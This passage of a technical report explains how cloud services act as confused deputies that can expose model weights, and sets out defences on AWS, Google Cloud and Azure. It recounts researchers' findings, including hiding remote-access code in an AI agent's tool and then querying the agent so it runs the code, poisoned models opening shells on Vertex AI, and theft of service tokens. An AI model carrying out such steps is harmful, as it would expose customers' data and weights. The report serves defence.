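AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes two versions of the problem. In one, the deputy is an outside company, the fictional Example Corp, which monitors its customers' AWS accounts to help them control costs. The developer creates a role whose trust policy names Example Corp's account, then gives Example Corp the role's ARN, the full identifier that AWS assigns to a resource.

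Another customer signs up with Example Corp and enters the developer's role ARN as its own. ARNs aren't secret, so this customer may have found or guessed it. Example Corp assumes the role, which the trust policy allows, and acts in the developer's account on behalf of the wrong customer.

The defence is an external ID, a value that Example Corp assigns to each customer. Say the developer's is 12345 and the other customer's is 67890. The developer adds this condition to the role's trust policy:

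```
"Condition": { "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "12345" } }
```

Whenever Example Corp assumes a role, it sends the ID of the customer it is working for. For the developer's requests it sends 12345, and AWS issues temporary credentials. If the other customer supplies the developer's role ARN, Example Corp still sends that customer's ID, 67890, and AWS refuses the request.

Unlike a password, an external ID doesn't have to be secret. Example Corp decides which ID to send, so the other customer gains nothing by learning the number 12345. If Example Corp let customers choose their own IDs, the other customer could enter 12345. AWS therefore requires Example Corp to control the IDs and give each customer a unique one. The developer has to trust the company to do this properly.

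### An AWS service that works for a stranger

In the other version, the deputy is an AWS service. CloudTrail, which records activity in AWS accounts, can write its logs to a bucket in a different account. If the bucket's policy allows CloudTrail's service principal without conditions, anyone who knows the bucket's name can set up CloudTrail in their own account to write there too, because the policy doesn't restrict who configured the service.

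Unwanted logs are mostly a nuisance, but the same gap in the CloudFront statement shown earlier could let a stranger read files. Suppose the developer releases the model only to approved researchers, who download it through special links that CloudFront checks. A stranger could create their own distribution, as a CloudFront setup is called, in a different account, point it at `weights-bucket` and leave out the link check. CloudFront would request the files under the same service principal it uses for the developer's distribution, and S3 would return them. The stranger would need the file names, but anyone who has seen `model-00217-of-00400` can guess the other 399.

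To close this gap, AWS services can attach information about the source of a request, meaning the resource the service is working for and the account and organization that own it. An organization in AWS is a group of accounts that a company manages together, and it can contain smaller groups called organizational units. A source condition compares this information with a value the customer has chosen. There are four keys for such conditions:

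| Condition key | The service must be working for | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| `aws:SourceArn` | A particular resource, or any that fits a pattern | `arn:aws:cloudfront::111122223333:distribution/E1WEIGHTS` |
| `aws:SourceAccount` | Any resource in a particular account | `111122223333` |
| `aws:SourceOrgPaths` | Any account in a particular organizational unit | `o-a1b2c3d4e5/r-ab12/ou-ab12-11111111/` |
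| `aws:SourceOrgID` | Any account in a particular organization | `o-a1b2c3d4e5` |

AWS's *Preventing cross-service confused deputy problems* describes `aws:SourceArn` with a complete ARN as the most effective protection. Some ARNs, including those of S3 buckets, contain no account number. AWS tells customers to add `aws:SourceAccount` for these, because otherwise the condition would not establish who owns the bucket.

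The two organization keys are easier to maintain. Without them, a company with hundreds of accounts would have to list each one, and the policy might exceed AWS's size limit. With `aws:SourceOrgID`, a new account gains access as soon as it joins the organization. But an intern's test account also gains access if the intern can set up the service there and point it at the weights.

A request can carry several values for `aws:SourceOrgPaths`, so a policy that tests this key needs an operator that compares sets, and AWS's example uses `ForAllValues`. This operator also returns true when the key has no values, as happens when the stranger's account belongs to no organization. An Allow statement with only that test would block strangers in other organizations but admit one with a standalone account. To prevent this, AWS's example also requires the key to have a value.

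### A bucket policy for the 400 files

The developer can replace the earlier CloudFront statement with this one:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Principal": { "Service": "cloudfront.amazonaws.com" },
"Action": "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::weights-bucket/model-*-of-00400",
"Condition": {
  "ArnEquals": {
    "aws:SourceArn": "arn:aws:cloudfront::111122223333:distribution/E1WEIGHTS"
  }
}
```

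CloudFront can now read only files whose names match the pattern, and only when it acts on behalf of the distribution `E1WEIGHTS` in the developer's account. A request made on behalf of the stranger's distribution carries a different ARN, so the policy statement doesn't apply. The ARN includes the account number, so a separate check of `aws:SourceAccount` is unnecessary.

If the old CloudFront statement is still in the policy, the stranger's distribution will continue to work, because S3 needs only one statement that allows a request. The condition also doesn't detect changes to the distribution itself. An employee who can edit `E1WEIGHTS` could turn off the check on links, and CloudFront would report the same source as before. The developer therefore has to protect the distribution's settings about as carefully as the bucket.

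Some services don't send source information in every situation. When they don't, a source condition in an Allow statement fails, and the service loses access even when it is working for the developer. AWS recommends source conditions wherever the service supports them, including for services that have their own safeguards. Some of these safeguards rely on file paths. For example, CloudTrail's sample policy lets it write only to a path that contains the customer's account number. Such a path can keep a stranger's logs out of the bucket, but it wouldn't prevent a stranger from reading weights already there.

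Source conditions on the bucket also don't work for SageMaker's service role, because AWS supplies the source keys only when a service calls directly under its service principal. A source condition should go in the role's trust policy, because the service uses its service principal when it assumes the role. Bedrock's trust policy for import jobs can include a source condition, and AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* shows a similar policy for model customization jobs. AWS checks the condition when it issues the role's temporary credentials, not each time the service reads a file.

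### A rule for the whole organization

A large developer may have hundreds of buckets, and somebody will eventually leave the source condition out of one of their policies. A resource control policy sets limits on resources across an organization. The following version of AWS's example denies access to S3 when a service is working for an outsider:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Principal": "*",
"Action": "s3:*",
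"Resource": "*",
"Condition": {
  "Bool": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "true" },
  "Null": { "aws:SourceAccount": "false" },
  "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:SourceOrgID": "o-a1b2c3d4e5" }
}
```

On their own, the first four lines would deny everyone every operation on every bucket, but AWS denies a request only if it meets all three tests under `Condition`.

The `Bool` condition matches requests that a service makes directly under its service principal. It doesn't match requests from the developer's engineers and programs, or from services that use service roles, service-linked roles or forward access sessions.

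`Null` checks whether a key is missing. The value `false` means the key must be present, so this test selects requests that contain a source account. AWS includes the test because some connections between services don't use the source keys. Without it, the policy would also deny those requests, which could break backups or logging across the company.

`StringNotEqualsIfExists` matches requests whose source is outside the developer's organization. The `IfExists` suffix makes the test succeed when there is no organization ID, so it also matches requests from strangers with standalone accounts, which don't have one. The `Null` test checks for the source account's number because every source account has one. If it checked for an organization ID instead, a stranger could avoid the policy by using a standalone account.

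Here is how the policy treats six requests for one of the weight files:

| Request | Does the policy deny it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CloudFront, for the developer's distribution | No | The organization ID matches |
| CloudFront, for a stranger in another organization | Yes | It meets all three tests |
| CloudFront, for a stranger with a standalone account | Yes | A missing organization ID counts as a mismatch |
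| A service that states no source account | No | It fails the `Null` test |
| SageMaker, through a service role | No | It fails the `Bool` test |
| An engineer, directly | No | It fails the `Bool` test |

A request that the organization-wide policy doesn't deny still needs another policy to allow it. If a service's requests don't include a source account and a bucket policy allows that service without conditions, the organization-wide policy adds no protection, and the developer has to look for safeguards in the service's documentation.

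The policy also treats all accounts in the organization alike, so an engineer on an unrelated team could still use a service to reach the weights if the bucket's own policy is loose. The developer needs the narrow condition on the bucket as well.

Network rules make these conditions more important. A rule that admits only the developer's private network also blocks service principals, so AWS shows customers how to exempt either all of them or one named service. A stranger who works through an exempted service also gets past the network rule, so the source condition has to stop the request.

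### Permission to act as an account on Google Cloud

Google's separate agents block most outsiders, but they don't protect against people in the same project. A junior employee, for example, might submit a job that runs under an account with more permissions than their own.

On Google Cloud, an engineer who attaches a customer-created service account to a machine or a job needs the `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` permission on that account. This permission serves much the same purpose as `iam:PassRole` on AWS, and an administrator can grant it for a single account. An engineer who lacks it on the account that can read the weights may still be able to start jobs, but not under that account.

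Some Google Cloud services did not always check whether users had permission to act as the service accounts they attached. According to Google Cloud, users of Cloud Composer, which schedules sequences of jobs, could once attach any service account in the project without permission to act as any of them. Users of Dataflow, Dataproc and Cloud Data Fusion could likewise attach the default service account for virtual machines, to which Google has often given the Editor role. These services were confused deputies by Gallo's definition, because a user could make them do things that the user had no right to do or to cause.

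Google now requires the `actAs` permission checks, but it left the old behaviour in place for organizations whose users depended on it. Those organizations have to enable the checks themselves, after granting the permission to everyone who legitimately needs it. A developer with an old Google Cloud organization should find out whether the exception still applies before relying on `actAs` as a barrier.

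By default, Google Cloud also prevents anyone from attaching a service account in one project to a resource in another. Google Cloud's *Attach service accounts to resources* explains that an administrator must first lift this restriction in the project that owns the account, then let the other service's agent create tokens for the account. This default suits a developer that keeps its weights and the accounts that can read them in a separate project.

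### A boundary around several projects

VPC Service Controls, another Google product, puts a perimeter around a group of projects and restricts requests that cross it. Administrators write exceptions as ingress rules for requests coming in and egress rules for requests going out. According to Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules*, both kinds of rule can specify identities and resources.

A perimeter can stop some copies that ordinary permissions would allow. Suppose an engineer is allowed to read the weights and to write to a bucket in a private project, and instructs a service to copy the weights there. The copy crosses the perimeter, so it fails unless an egress rule allows it. Native, a security vendor, describes insiders who act entirely within their own permissions as one of the threats the product addresses.

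Google's own services sometimes need an exception to the perimeter. Cloud Build, which turns source code into finished software, runs on machines in a Google-owned project called a tenant project. These machines are outside the perimeter even if the developer's project is inside it. If builds need protected files, Google Cloud tells customers to admit the Cloud Build service account explicitly. Anyone who can submit a build may then be able to run code with access through the perimeter, so the developer also has to control who can submit builds.

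*Google adds agent controls to VPC Service Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google added "agent identities" to these rules in June 2026. The term refers to autonomous AI agents that customers run, not to service agents.

### Resource instance rules on Azure

Azure's closest counterpart to `aws:SourceArn` is a resource instance rule, which is part of a storage account's firewall. It admits one particular resource, such as a machine-learning workspace, and the firewall checks the resource's managed identity. To let a workspace read the weights, an administrator goes through these steps:

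1. Give the workspace a managed identity.
2. Add a rule to the firewall with the resource type `Microsoft.MachineLearningServices/workspaces` and the ID of that workspace.
3. Assign the managed identity the Storage Blob Data Reader role on the weights.

The workspace needs both the rule and the role. Microsoft's *Configure resource instance rules and trusted services* explains that the rule grants only network access, and the role determines what the workspace can do with that access. The workspace must also belong to the same tenant (one customer's directory of identities) as the storage account. Another customer's workspace is in a different tenant, so an administrator could not add it even by mistake.

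The same guide says the trusted services exception opens the storage account to every instance of every service on Microsoft's list, which seems to include other customers' resources. Microsoft's reference documentation describes a narrower exception. Services with a fixed set of operations must be registered in the customer's own tenant, and the others, including Azure Machine Learning, still need suitable permissions. Even so, Microsoft recommends resource instance rules for access to specific resources.

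An insider who controls the firewall settings can add a rule for their own workspace. Microsoft's *Trusted access based on a managed identity* lists this as a way for attackers to keep access to a storage account. The workspace still needs a role before it can read anything, so it is safer if different people manage the firewall and the roles.

### Stolen credentials

Most of these defences are meant for trickery, in which the service's credentials stay where they belong. They do much less once code inside a service has stolen a token:

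| Defence | Against a tricked service | Against stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|
| External ID | Stops other customers of the same outside company | No effect once a thief has the role's temporary credentials |
| Source conditions, on a bucket or across an organization | Stop strangers if the service calls under its service principal and states the source | No effect on a thief who uses a service role's credentials |
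| Google's separate agents | Stop strangers, but not colleagues who share the project's agents | A stolen token keeps the agent's access until it expires |
| Permission to act as a service account | Stops colleagues who lack the permission | No effect once a thief has the account's token |
| VPC Service Controls | Can block copies that leave the perimeter | Can block a token used from outside the perimeter |
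| Azure resource instance rules | Keep out resources without a rule, including those in other tenants | Probably little effect |

A service principal's own credentials are harder to steal than a service role's, because customers' code doesn't normally run with them. If malicious code in a SageMaker container sends the service role's credentials to a thief, the thief's requests reach S3 as ordinary requests from the role, with no source for S3 to compare.

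The entry for Azure is less certain. According to Microsoft's description of the attack, a resource instance rule admits a resource based on its managed identity, regardless of the address it connects from. If so, someone who stole a workspace's token could probably use it from elsewhere to get through the firewall.

### Trust in the stated source

None of these defences helps against a compromised or dishonest provider. Source conditions also require the customer to trust the calling service, which, according to AWS, passes the source's account number and ARN to the service that holds the data. S3 can compare the account number from CloudFront with the one in the policy, but the customer cannot independently check that CloudFront sent the right one.

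If a bug let a stranger influence that value, S3 would accept the request as the developer's own. Gallo assumes that this forgery does not happen. A service could cause it by confusing two customers while preparing a request, even if no employee was dishonest.

Customers already trust S3 to enforce their policies, but these conditions also require them to trust that every service allowed by the bucket's policy provides correct source information. A developer can limit this risk by letting as few services as possible read the weights under their service principals.

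## Cases in which service identities exposed customer data

Between 2020 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly got cloud services to use their own access on behalf of someone who lacked it. Some of the flaws let a stranger reach another customer's data. Others, on Google's machine learning services, let a junior colleague or malicious code reach data across a shared project. All the cases below were researchers' tests, not attacks. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell cloud security, which gives them a commercial reason to make findings sound alarming, but the providers changed something after nearly every report.

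### A private file fetched as a readme

In November 2020, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, listed the AWS services that work across accounts and looked for any that a stranger could use to access another customer's resources. They found three in ten days, according to Wiz's *Black Hat 2021* (2021). The most serious flaw was in the Serverless Application Repository, where customers publish small applications. The service fetches an application's code, readme and license from the publisher's bucket. AWS's default policy for these buckets let the service principal read every file, with no source condition.

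*Breaking the Isolation* (Tamari and Luttwak, 2021), a slide deck from the Black Hat security conference, shows an attack that required an AWS account of the attacker's own and the names of the victim's bucket and file. The attacker updates their own application and gives the address of the victim's file as its readme. The service requests the file under its service principal, and S3 returns it because the bucket's policy names that service. According to Wiz, this worked even if the victim's account had no connection to the internet.

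The slides show the attack on a configuration file. The service may well have refused to accept a 5 GB weight file as a readme, but a bucket that holds application code often holds passwords too, and an attacker might have used one to get to the weights.

The other two services were CloudTrail and AWS Config, which records how a customer has set up its resources. An attacker could use them to write to another customer's bucket but not to read from it. CloudTrail's sample policy already limited the service to a path containing the bucket owner's account number, but this did not prevent the attack. AWS fixed the problem by stopping customers from entering "AWSLogs", the start of that path, as a prefix of their own. Before the fix, an attacker could presumably enter the victim's path.

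Tamari and Luttwak reported the flaws on November 30, 2020, and AWS resolved them by January 26, 2021. AWS added a source condition to the default policy for the Serverless Application Repository. It could not edit customers' existing policies, so it emailed those customers and posted alerts in their accounts. Five months later, Wiz surveyed a sample of AWS environments and found that over 90% of the repository's buckets were still open to the attack. Over 25% of the environments still had the old CloudTrail policy. Wiz cautioned that its sample might not represent AWS customers in general.

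Wiz wrote that an attacker could take data this way "without leaving a trace", but did not say which logs it had checked. AWS does not record file reads by default, so many victims would have had no log entry of the theft.

### AppSync and a field name in lower case

*A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (Datadog Security Labs, 2022) describes a flaw in AppSync, an AWS service for building the interfaces through which apps fetch their data. Researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, found it on September 1, 2022. AppSync uses a service role, so the weak point was the role's trust policy rather than a bucket policy.

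A customer who connects AppSync to a data source gives it the ARN of a role to assume. AppSync checked that the role belonged to the customer's own account, but it looked for the ARN only under a field name with specific capitalization. When the researchers wrote the name entirely in lower case, the check missed it but the rest of the service accepted it, so AppSync assumed a role in someone else's account.

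The attacker needed only an AWS account and the ARN of a role that trusted AppSync, and could then reach whatever the role's permissions allowed. In the demonstration, the researchers copied the whole database of a fictional event-planning company. A role with permission to read the 400 weight files would have exposed those instead.

AWS reproduced the attack the next day and fixed the flaw on September 6. Customers did not have to do anything, because the faulty check was inside AppSync. A source condition in the role's trust policy might also have stopped the attack, if AppSync sent the attacker's account as the source.

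CloudTrail in the victim's account recorded AppSync assuming the role. The entry listed `appsync.amazonaws.com` as the caller, source address and user agent. The excerpt that Datadog Security Labs published contains nothing about the attacker's account, and the researchers warned that the activity would look like AppSync's normal work. They suggested looking for a burst of denied requests, which an attacker might cause by testing the role's permissions, or for an operation the role had never performed. An attacker who already knew what the role normally did could avoid both.

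AWS (2022) searched its logs back to the launch of AppSync and "conclusively determined" that the only activity of this kind was between accounts the researcher owned. To do that, AWS must have had records, unavailable to its customers, that connected each use of a role to the account behind it.

A similar problem appeared in Amplify, another AWS service for building apps. Datadog Security Labs (2024) found roles that outsiders could assume from other accounts. AWS blocked one variant on February 28, 2024, and another on April 8.

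### Microsoft's Actor tokens

The most far-reaching flaw was in the tokens Microsoft's services use to communicate with each other. It affected Entra ID, the Microsoft service that manages customers' directories of users, applications and roles. Dirk-jan Mollema, a security researcher, found the flaw in July 2025. In *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025), he estimates that he could have taken over every customer's directory in the world, except probably those in Microsoft's separate clouds for certain countries.

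When Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, calls another service on a user's behalf, it can request an Actor token. It puts the Actor token inside an unsigned token that names the user, so for the next 24 hours it can name any user without contacting Entra ID again. Nobody can revoke the Actor token during that time.

Exchange is a first-party application with an entry in each customer's tenant. Mollema used a credential on that entry to obtain an Actor token in his own test tenant, then changed the tenant ID in the outer token to that of another tenant he controlled. Azure AD Graph, an older interface to the directory, accepted the token and returned the other tenant's data because it did not check that the Actor token came from that tenant.

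An attacker without an account in the victim's tenant needed only the tenant's ID, which is public, and the internal number of one of its users. Microsoft assigns these numbers in increasing order, so Mollema thought an attacker could guess one in minutes to hours. Using guest accounts was quicker, because a tenant stores each guest's number from their home tenant. An attacker could have read these numbers to move from tenant to tenant. Mollema tested the individual steps only in his own tenants.

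By impersonating an ordinary user, the attacker could read personal details, groups, roles, security policies, application permissions and recovery keys for encrypted disks. By impersonating a Global Admin, the most powerful kind of user, the attacker could also change the directory. Reaching stored weights would have taken a few more steps. Global Admins can give themselves rights over the company's Azure subscriptions, and with those rights the attacker could have assigned a role that allows reading the files.

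The victim's logs had no record of the directory reads. Microsoft did not log when it issued Actor tokens, and according to Mollema, such an entry would have appeared in the attacker's tenant in any case. Azure AD Graph did not generally offer customers a log of the requests it received, although its successor, Microsoft Graph, does.

Changes usually left audit entries, but these seemed to show a legitimate Global Admin at work. Mollema noticed that the entries combined the administrator's username with the display name of Exchange, an oddity that made them identifiable. He published a search for such entries that excludes some group operations, for which Microsoft's services use Actor tokens legitimately. The search can find changes an attacker made, but it cannot detect an attacker who only read data.

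Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide on July 17, three days after the report. On August 6 it blocked applications from using credentials on their tenant entries to request Actor tokens for Azure AD Graph. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, lists a severity of 10 out of 10. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft told customers in a September 4 notice that they did not need to do anything.

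Customers also could not have done much beforehand, because Actor tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the rules a customer sets for who may sign in and from where. Gallo's assumption that nobody can forge a request's origin did not hold, because Azure AD Graph relied on a tenant ID that anyone with an Actor token could rewrite.

### Other teams' models on Vertex AI

Google gives each project its own service agents, which keeps out most outsiders, but people who share a project also share its agents. Vertex AI runs customers' code on Google's machines. That code can query a local address, called the metadata service, for the access token of whatever identity Google has attached to the machine, so anyone who controls the code can get that identity's access.

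*ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two attacks that relied on this. In one, the researchers submitted a custom training job, which runs code that the customer supplies, and their code gave them remote control of the machine. The job ran as the custom code service agent, which could create, delete, read and write every storage bucket in the project and access every BigQuery table. The attacker needed only permission to create custom jobs. An engineer with no access to `weights-bucket` could have submitted a job that copied all 400 files.

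In the other attack scenario, someone puts a poisoned model in a public repository, and a data scientist downloads it and deploys it on Vertex AI. The researchers altered a model so that it opened a remote command line when it started. The model ran in one of Google's tenant projects, under an account named `custom-online-prediction`.

That account had read-only access, but the access extended beyond the model it was running. Unit 42 could see two other clusters of machines in the tenant project and download the container images of other teams' deployments. It could also copy the buckets where Google had placed the files of every deployed model. ID numbers in the file paths let the researchers match the copies to models listed in the customer's own project.

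Some of the copied files were adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google did not let customers export fine-tuned language models, but the adapter files were in the buckets. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so a thief without that model could not run the copy. Unit 42 warned that thieves could still use adapters to replicate a company's tuning and might extract sensitive information from them.

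Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 did not explain how, and reported nothing about the customer's logs. In the attack through a deployed model, the thief copied files from Google's buckets, so a data-access log on the customer's original bucket would presumably have recorded nothing at the time of the theft.

### A Viewer with full control of the machine

The custom code service agent was also used in Ray on Vertex AI, which Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined fourteen months later in *Double Agent*, published on January 15. Ray is a library that spreads a computation over many machines, one of which, the head node, coordinates the others. Google automatically attached the agent to the head node.

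The attack required the Vertex AI Viewer role, which is meant for read-only access. A person with that role could open the cluster's page in Google's console and click "Head node interactive shell", which opened a command line with full control of the machine. From there, they could request the service agent's token. Shparaga and Hasson found that the token gave read and write access to storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data. It did not work for managing identities, although the agent's role included some permissions of that kind.

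They also attacked Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and uses tools, such as a search or a calculator, to do it. Service agents are unrelated to AI agents, but Agent Engine runs AI agents under a service agent's identity. By default, this was the Reasoning Engine Service Agent.

The attacker needed permission to update an existing AI agent. Shparaga and Hasson hid code for remote access in a currency conversion tool, then sent the agent a query that made it use the tool. Deployment normally involves uploading files to a bucket, but they found that a public bucket in any account also worked, so the attacker needed no storage permission in the victim's project. The stolen token let them read users' chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and files in the project's buckets.

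Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether to change anything. Google's position has some merit, since a service that runs customers' code has to run it under some identity. It is much harder to defend for the Ray cluster, because an administrator who grants a Viewer role does not expect the recipient to be able to overwrite files, and nothing in the role's name would lead them to check.

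Shparaga and Hasson recommended restricting the relevant permissions and using a Google feature that monitors Agent Engine for threats. They did not say what the customer's audit logs recorded during either attack.

### An AI agent that could read every bucket

On March 31, 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published another study of Agent Engine, *Double Agents*. It considers a different attacker, one who puts malicious code in the AI agent itself. A developer might deploy an agent that somebody else wrote without noticing what one of its tools does. The researchers built such an agent with Google's Agent Development Kit and gave it a tool that requested the service agent's token each time anyone used the agent.

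The token belonged to the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, the same identity as in XM Cyber's Agent Engine attack, which Shparaga and Hasson had published ten weeks earlier. Its default permissions let anyone holding the token list all the buckets in the customer's project and read every file in them. If the developer in the example had deployed this AI agent in the project that held the weights, the AI agent's author could have copied the whole model. The storage permissions Unit 42 listed for the service agent did not let it change or delete the files, unlike those of the custom code agent.

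The token also gave access to some of Google's own storage. The researchers downloaded private container images that form the core of the service and found deployment files in the tenant project. One file referred to a restricted Google bucket, but they were denied access to it.

The token's scopes, which limit the Google products it can be used with, included Gmail and Google Drive. The service agent had no permissions in either by default, so the researchers could not read anyone's mail. Unit 42 still objected that customers could not narrow the scopes.

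Unit 42 did not report what the customer's audit logs showed. Its researchers did use Google's log viewer, but to find the names of Google's private repositories, which had appeared there during deployment.

### What Google changed

Google did more in response to this report than it had in January. It revised its documentation to explain which accounts and service agents Vertex AI uses. It also changed the Agent Development Kit's deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Unit 42 did not say exactly what changed. Google recommended that customers supply their own service account, with only the permissions the AI agent needs. It also assured the researchers that the service agent could not alter the images that other customers' deployments use.

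SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* reports that the remedy for the excessive permissions is the revised documentation and this advice. Both rely on customers to make the changes themselves, and Wiz's survey after AWS changed its default policy is a reason to doubt that most will.

Google has since absorbed Vertex AI into a larger product, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. Agent Engine is now called Agent Runtime in the documentation. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* still lists the Reasoning Engine Service Agent as the default identity, shared by all the AI agents that use it. A developer who keeps this default should check whether its role still includes permission to read files.

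Google now recommends using an agent identity, which belongs to a single AI agent. By default it can write logs, call models, and use its own sessions and memories, but it has no general access to the project's files. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, each of the identity's tokens is tied to a certificate on the machine where the agent runs, and Google's services reject the token if somebody presents it from elsewhere. Developers can switch this protection off, but Google strongly discourages it.

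Agent identities also improve the logs. According to Google Cloud, an entry shows both the AI agent and the user when the agent acts on a user's behalf, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority.

### Shared code in Dialogflow CX

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building customer-service chatbots. The data security company Varonis reported a flaw in it to Google in November 2025 and published the details on July 7, 2026. The flaw did not expose model weights, but it is relevant here because the attack took place on a machine whose activity the customer could not see.

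Developers can add pieces of Python code, called Code Blocks, to a chatbot. Within a project, all chatbots with Code Blocks shared one environment, on machines that Google managed. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how a person with permission to edit a single chatbot could write a Code Block that replaced a system file in the shared environment. The attacker's code would then run whenever any of those chatbots used a Code Block. It could read whole conversations and make a chatbot ask its users for their passwords.

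The environment had open internet access even when the customer's project was inside a VPC Service Controls perimeter, so an attacker could send the conversations outside the perimeter. The code could also obtain a token from the metadata service. Unlike the tokens on Vertex AI, this one gave little further access, because it belonged to a Google-managed service account with few permissions.

Google's logging service recorded neither the replacement of the file nor the code inside it. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block, and the chatbot's settings would look normal again. Varonis called detection "nearly impossible". The Hacker News (2026) judged it hard but possible, because the edits that set up the attack leave traces. Varonis recommends searching for edits by unusual users, from unfamiliar addresses or at odd times. Failed requests are also worth reading, since their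 error messages may contain output from malicious code.

Google released a partial fix in April 2026 and completed it in June. According to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google spokesperson said customers did not need to do anything. Varonis says that it and Google both recommend auditing past edits. The two statements are compatible if Google was referring only to the fix. Customers who want to know whether anybody used the flaw before June still have to search for evidence, and the log has no entry for the most important step.

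Dialogflow CX had another serious flaw at around the same time. *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports that a user with certain roles could import a malicious playbook (the instructions a chatbot follows) and possibly take over the whole project. Google patched the flaw on March 15, 2026.

### Confused deputy or stolen credentials

Shparaga and Hasson call their attacks on Vertex AI confused deputy attacks because the attacker gains privileges beyond those needed to start the attack. That is true of almost any privilege escalation, including one that starts with a stolen password. Gallo's narrower definition requires the deputy to perform the forbidden operation as a result of the attacker's request. If somebody copies a token from a Ray cluster and uses it on a laptop to download weights, the laptop, not a Google service, performs the read under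 the service agent's name, so this part of the attack is credential theft.

The earlier part, before the theft, fits the researchers' label better. Vertex AI ran the user's code where it could reach a powerful token, which let the user act as the service with permissions the user had no right to. Cloud Composer and Dataflow once had much the same flaw with attached service accounts.

Different defenses work against the two parts. A permission check can prevent the lending. According to Google Cloud, a developer needs the Service Account User role on a custom service account to deploy an AI agent with it. This role includes the `actAs` permission. The instructions list no comparable role for the default service agent. Using a custom account therefore adds a check on who may use the identity and lets the developer narrow what it can do.

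Certificate-bound tokens protect against token theft, because a token copied to an attacker's laptop fails there. They don't stop malicious code on the machine where the token is valid from reading the weights and sending them out, if the network allows it. Narrow permissions help in both situations, because an identity that cannot read `weights-bucket` is useless for stealing the model, wherever the attacker's code runs. Source conditions, the main defense against strangers on AWS, would not stop a colleague whose job runs in the developer's own account.

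In June 2025, Tenable, another security company, found a flaw in Dialogflow that shows how closely related the confused deputy problem and token theft can be. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025), a user who could edit a chatbot's tools could change the address a tool contacted and make the tool identify itself as the Dialogflow service agent. If the address belonged to a program on Cloud Run, the user could start that program without permission. This was a confused deputy in the strict sense, because Dialogflow made the call itself. If the address belonged to the attacker's server, the same setting would have sent the service agent's token to the attacker. Google marked the flaw as fixed on October 11, 2025.

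| Case | Who used the service's access | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Serverless Application Repository | The service, for a stranger | A source condition in the bucket's policy |
| AppSync | The service, for a stranger | A correct check of the role's account; possibly a source condition in the trust policy |
| Actor tokens | The attacker, with a rewritten tenant ID | A check that only Microsoft could add |
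| Vertex AI custom jobs, Ray clusters and Agent Engine | The attacker's code, with the service agent's token | Narrower permissions and a check on who may use the identity |
| Deployed models on Vertex AI | The attacker's code, with an account in Google's tenant project | Separation between models, which Google controls; separate projects for untested models |
| Dialogflow tools | The service, at an address the attacker chose | Limits on who may edit tools and where the token can go |
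| Dialogflow Code Blocks | The attacker's code, in a shared environment | Separation between chatbots, which Google controls |

### What is known about real attacks

None of these reports describes a criminal or a government using the flaws, but the evidence that none did varies in strength. For AppSync, AWS searched records covering the service's whole history and said it had ruled out abuse. For Actor tokens, Mollema reports that Microsoft found no abuse in its internal telemetry, but he does not say how far back the data went or whether it would have captured every read. For Code Blocks, a Google spokesperson told Axios that the company had "no known indication of customer compromise", which is a weaker claim than AWS's. The reports on the Serverless Application Repository and Vertex AI do not mention any search for past attacks.

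Attackers steal service credentials when they can, as the intruders at Hugging Face and Fireworks AI did. Customers of AWS, Google or Microsoft who want to rule out similar abuse of the flaws described here mostly have to rely on the provider's assurances.

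## What AWS logs record when a service reads a file

When SageMaker reads `model-00217-of-00400` and the developer wants to know why, CloudTrail will have a record of the read only if the developer had already turned on data events. CloudTrail's free event history doesn't include the read, because it covers only the last 90 days of management events, AWS's term for requests that create, change or inspect resources.

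### Turning on data events

An administrator first creates a trail, which specifies which events CloudTrail keeps and which bucket receives the log files. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, the administrator then selects data events, chooses S3 as the resource type, and picks a ready-made template or writes a custom selector. A custom selector for the weights bucket needs three conditions: the event must be a data event, the resource must be an S3 file, and the file's ARN must start with `arn:aws:s3:::weights-bucket/`.

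Limiting the selector to `GetObject`, the usual operation for reading a file, may save money, but it would miss S3's `CopyObject` operation, which copies a file to another bucket without a download.

The "Exclude AWS service initiated events" template is a poor choice for this purpose. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, it drops events that services generate themselves and everything services do through service-linked roles. A developer who chose it to reduce noise would lose the records of some of the reads that are hardest to explain.

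The log files should go to a different bucket from the weights. Otherwise, delivering each log file writes to the logged bucket, which creates another event. AWS suggests using a bucket in a separate account as one way to avoid this loop. A separate account also makes it harder for an intruder who has taken over the weights account to delete the logs.

A new trail starts logging immediately. Entries typically arrive within five minutes, but AWS delivers them on a best-effort basis, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody read the file. If an entry arrives late, CloudTrail can add an `addendum` field that gives the reason. One possible reason is an outage that kept a service from logging, which AWS calls "exceptionally rare".

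### One read through SageMaker

The read at 2:14 is the last of several events, and CloudTrail records the earlier ones as management events:

1. An engineer sends the CreateModel request, which names the execution role. According to AWS, CloudTrail captures all requests to SageMaker, including who made them and from which address.
2. SageMaker takes on the role. CloudTrail records an `AssumeRole` event in the account that owns the role, and the caller's type is `AWSService`.
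3. SageMaker uses the temporary credentials to send S3 a `GetObject` request for the file.
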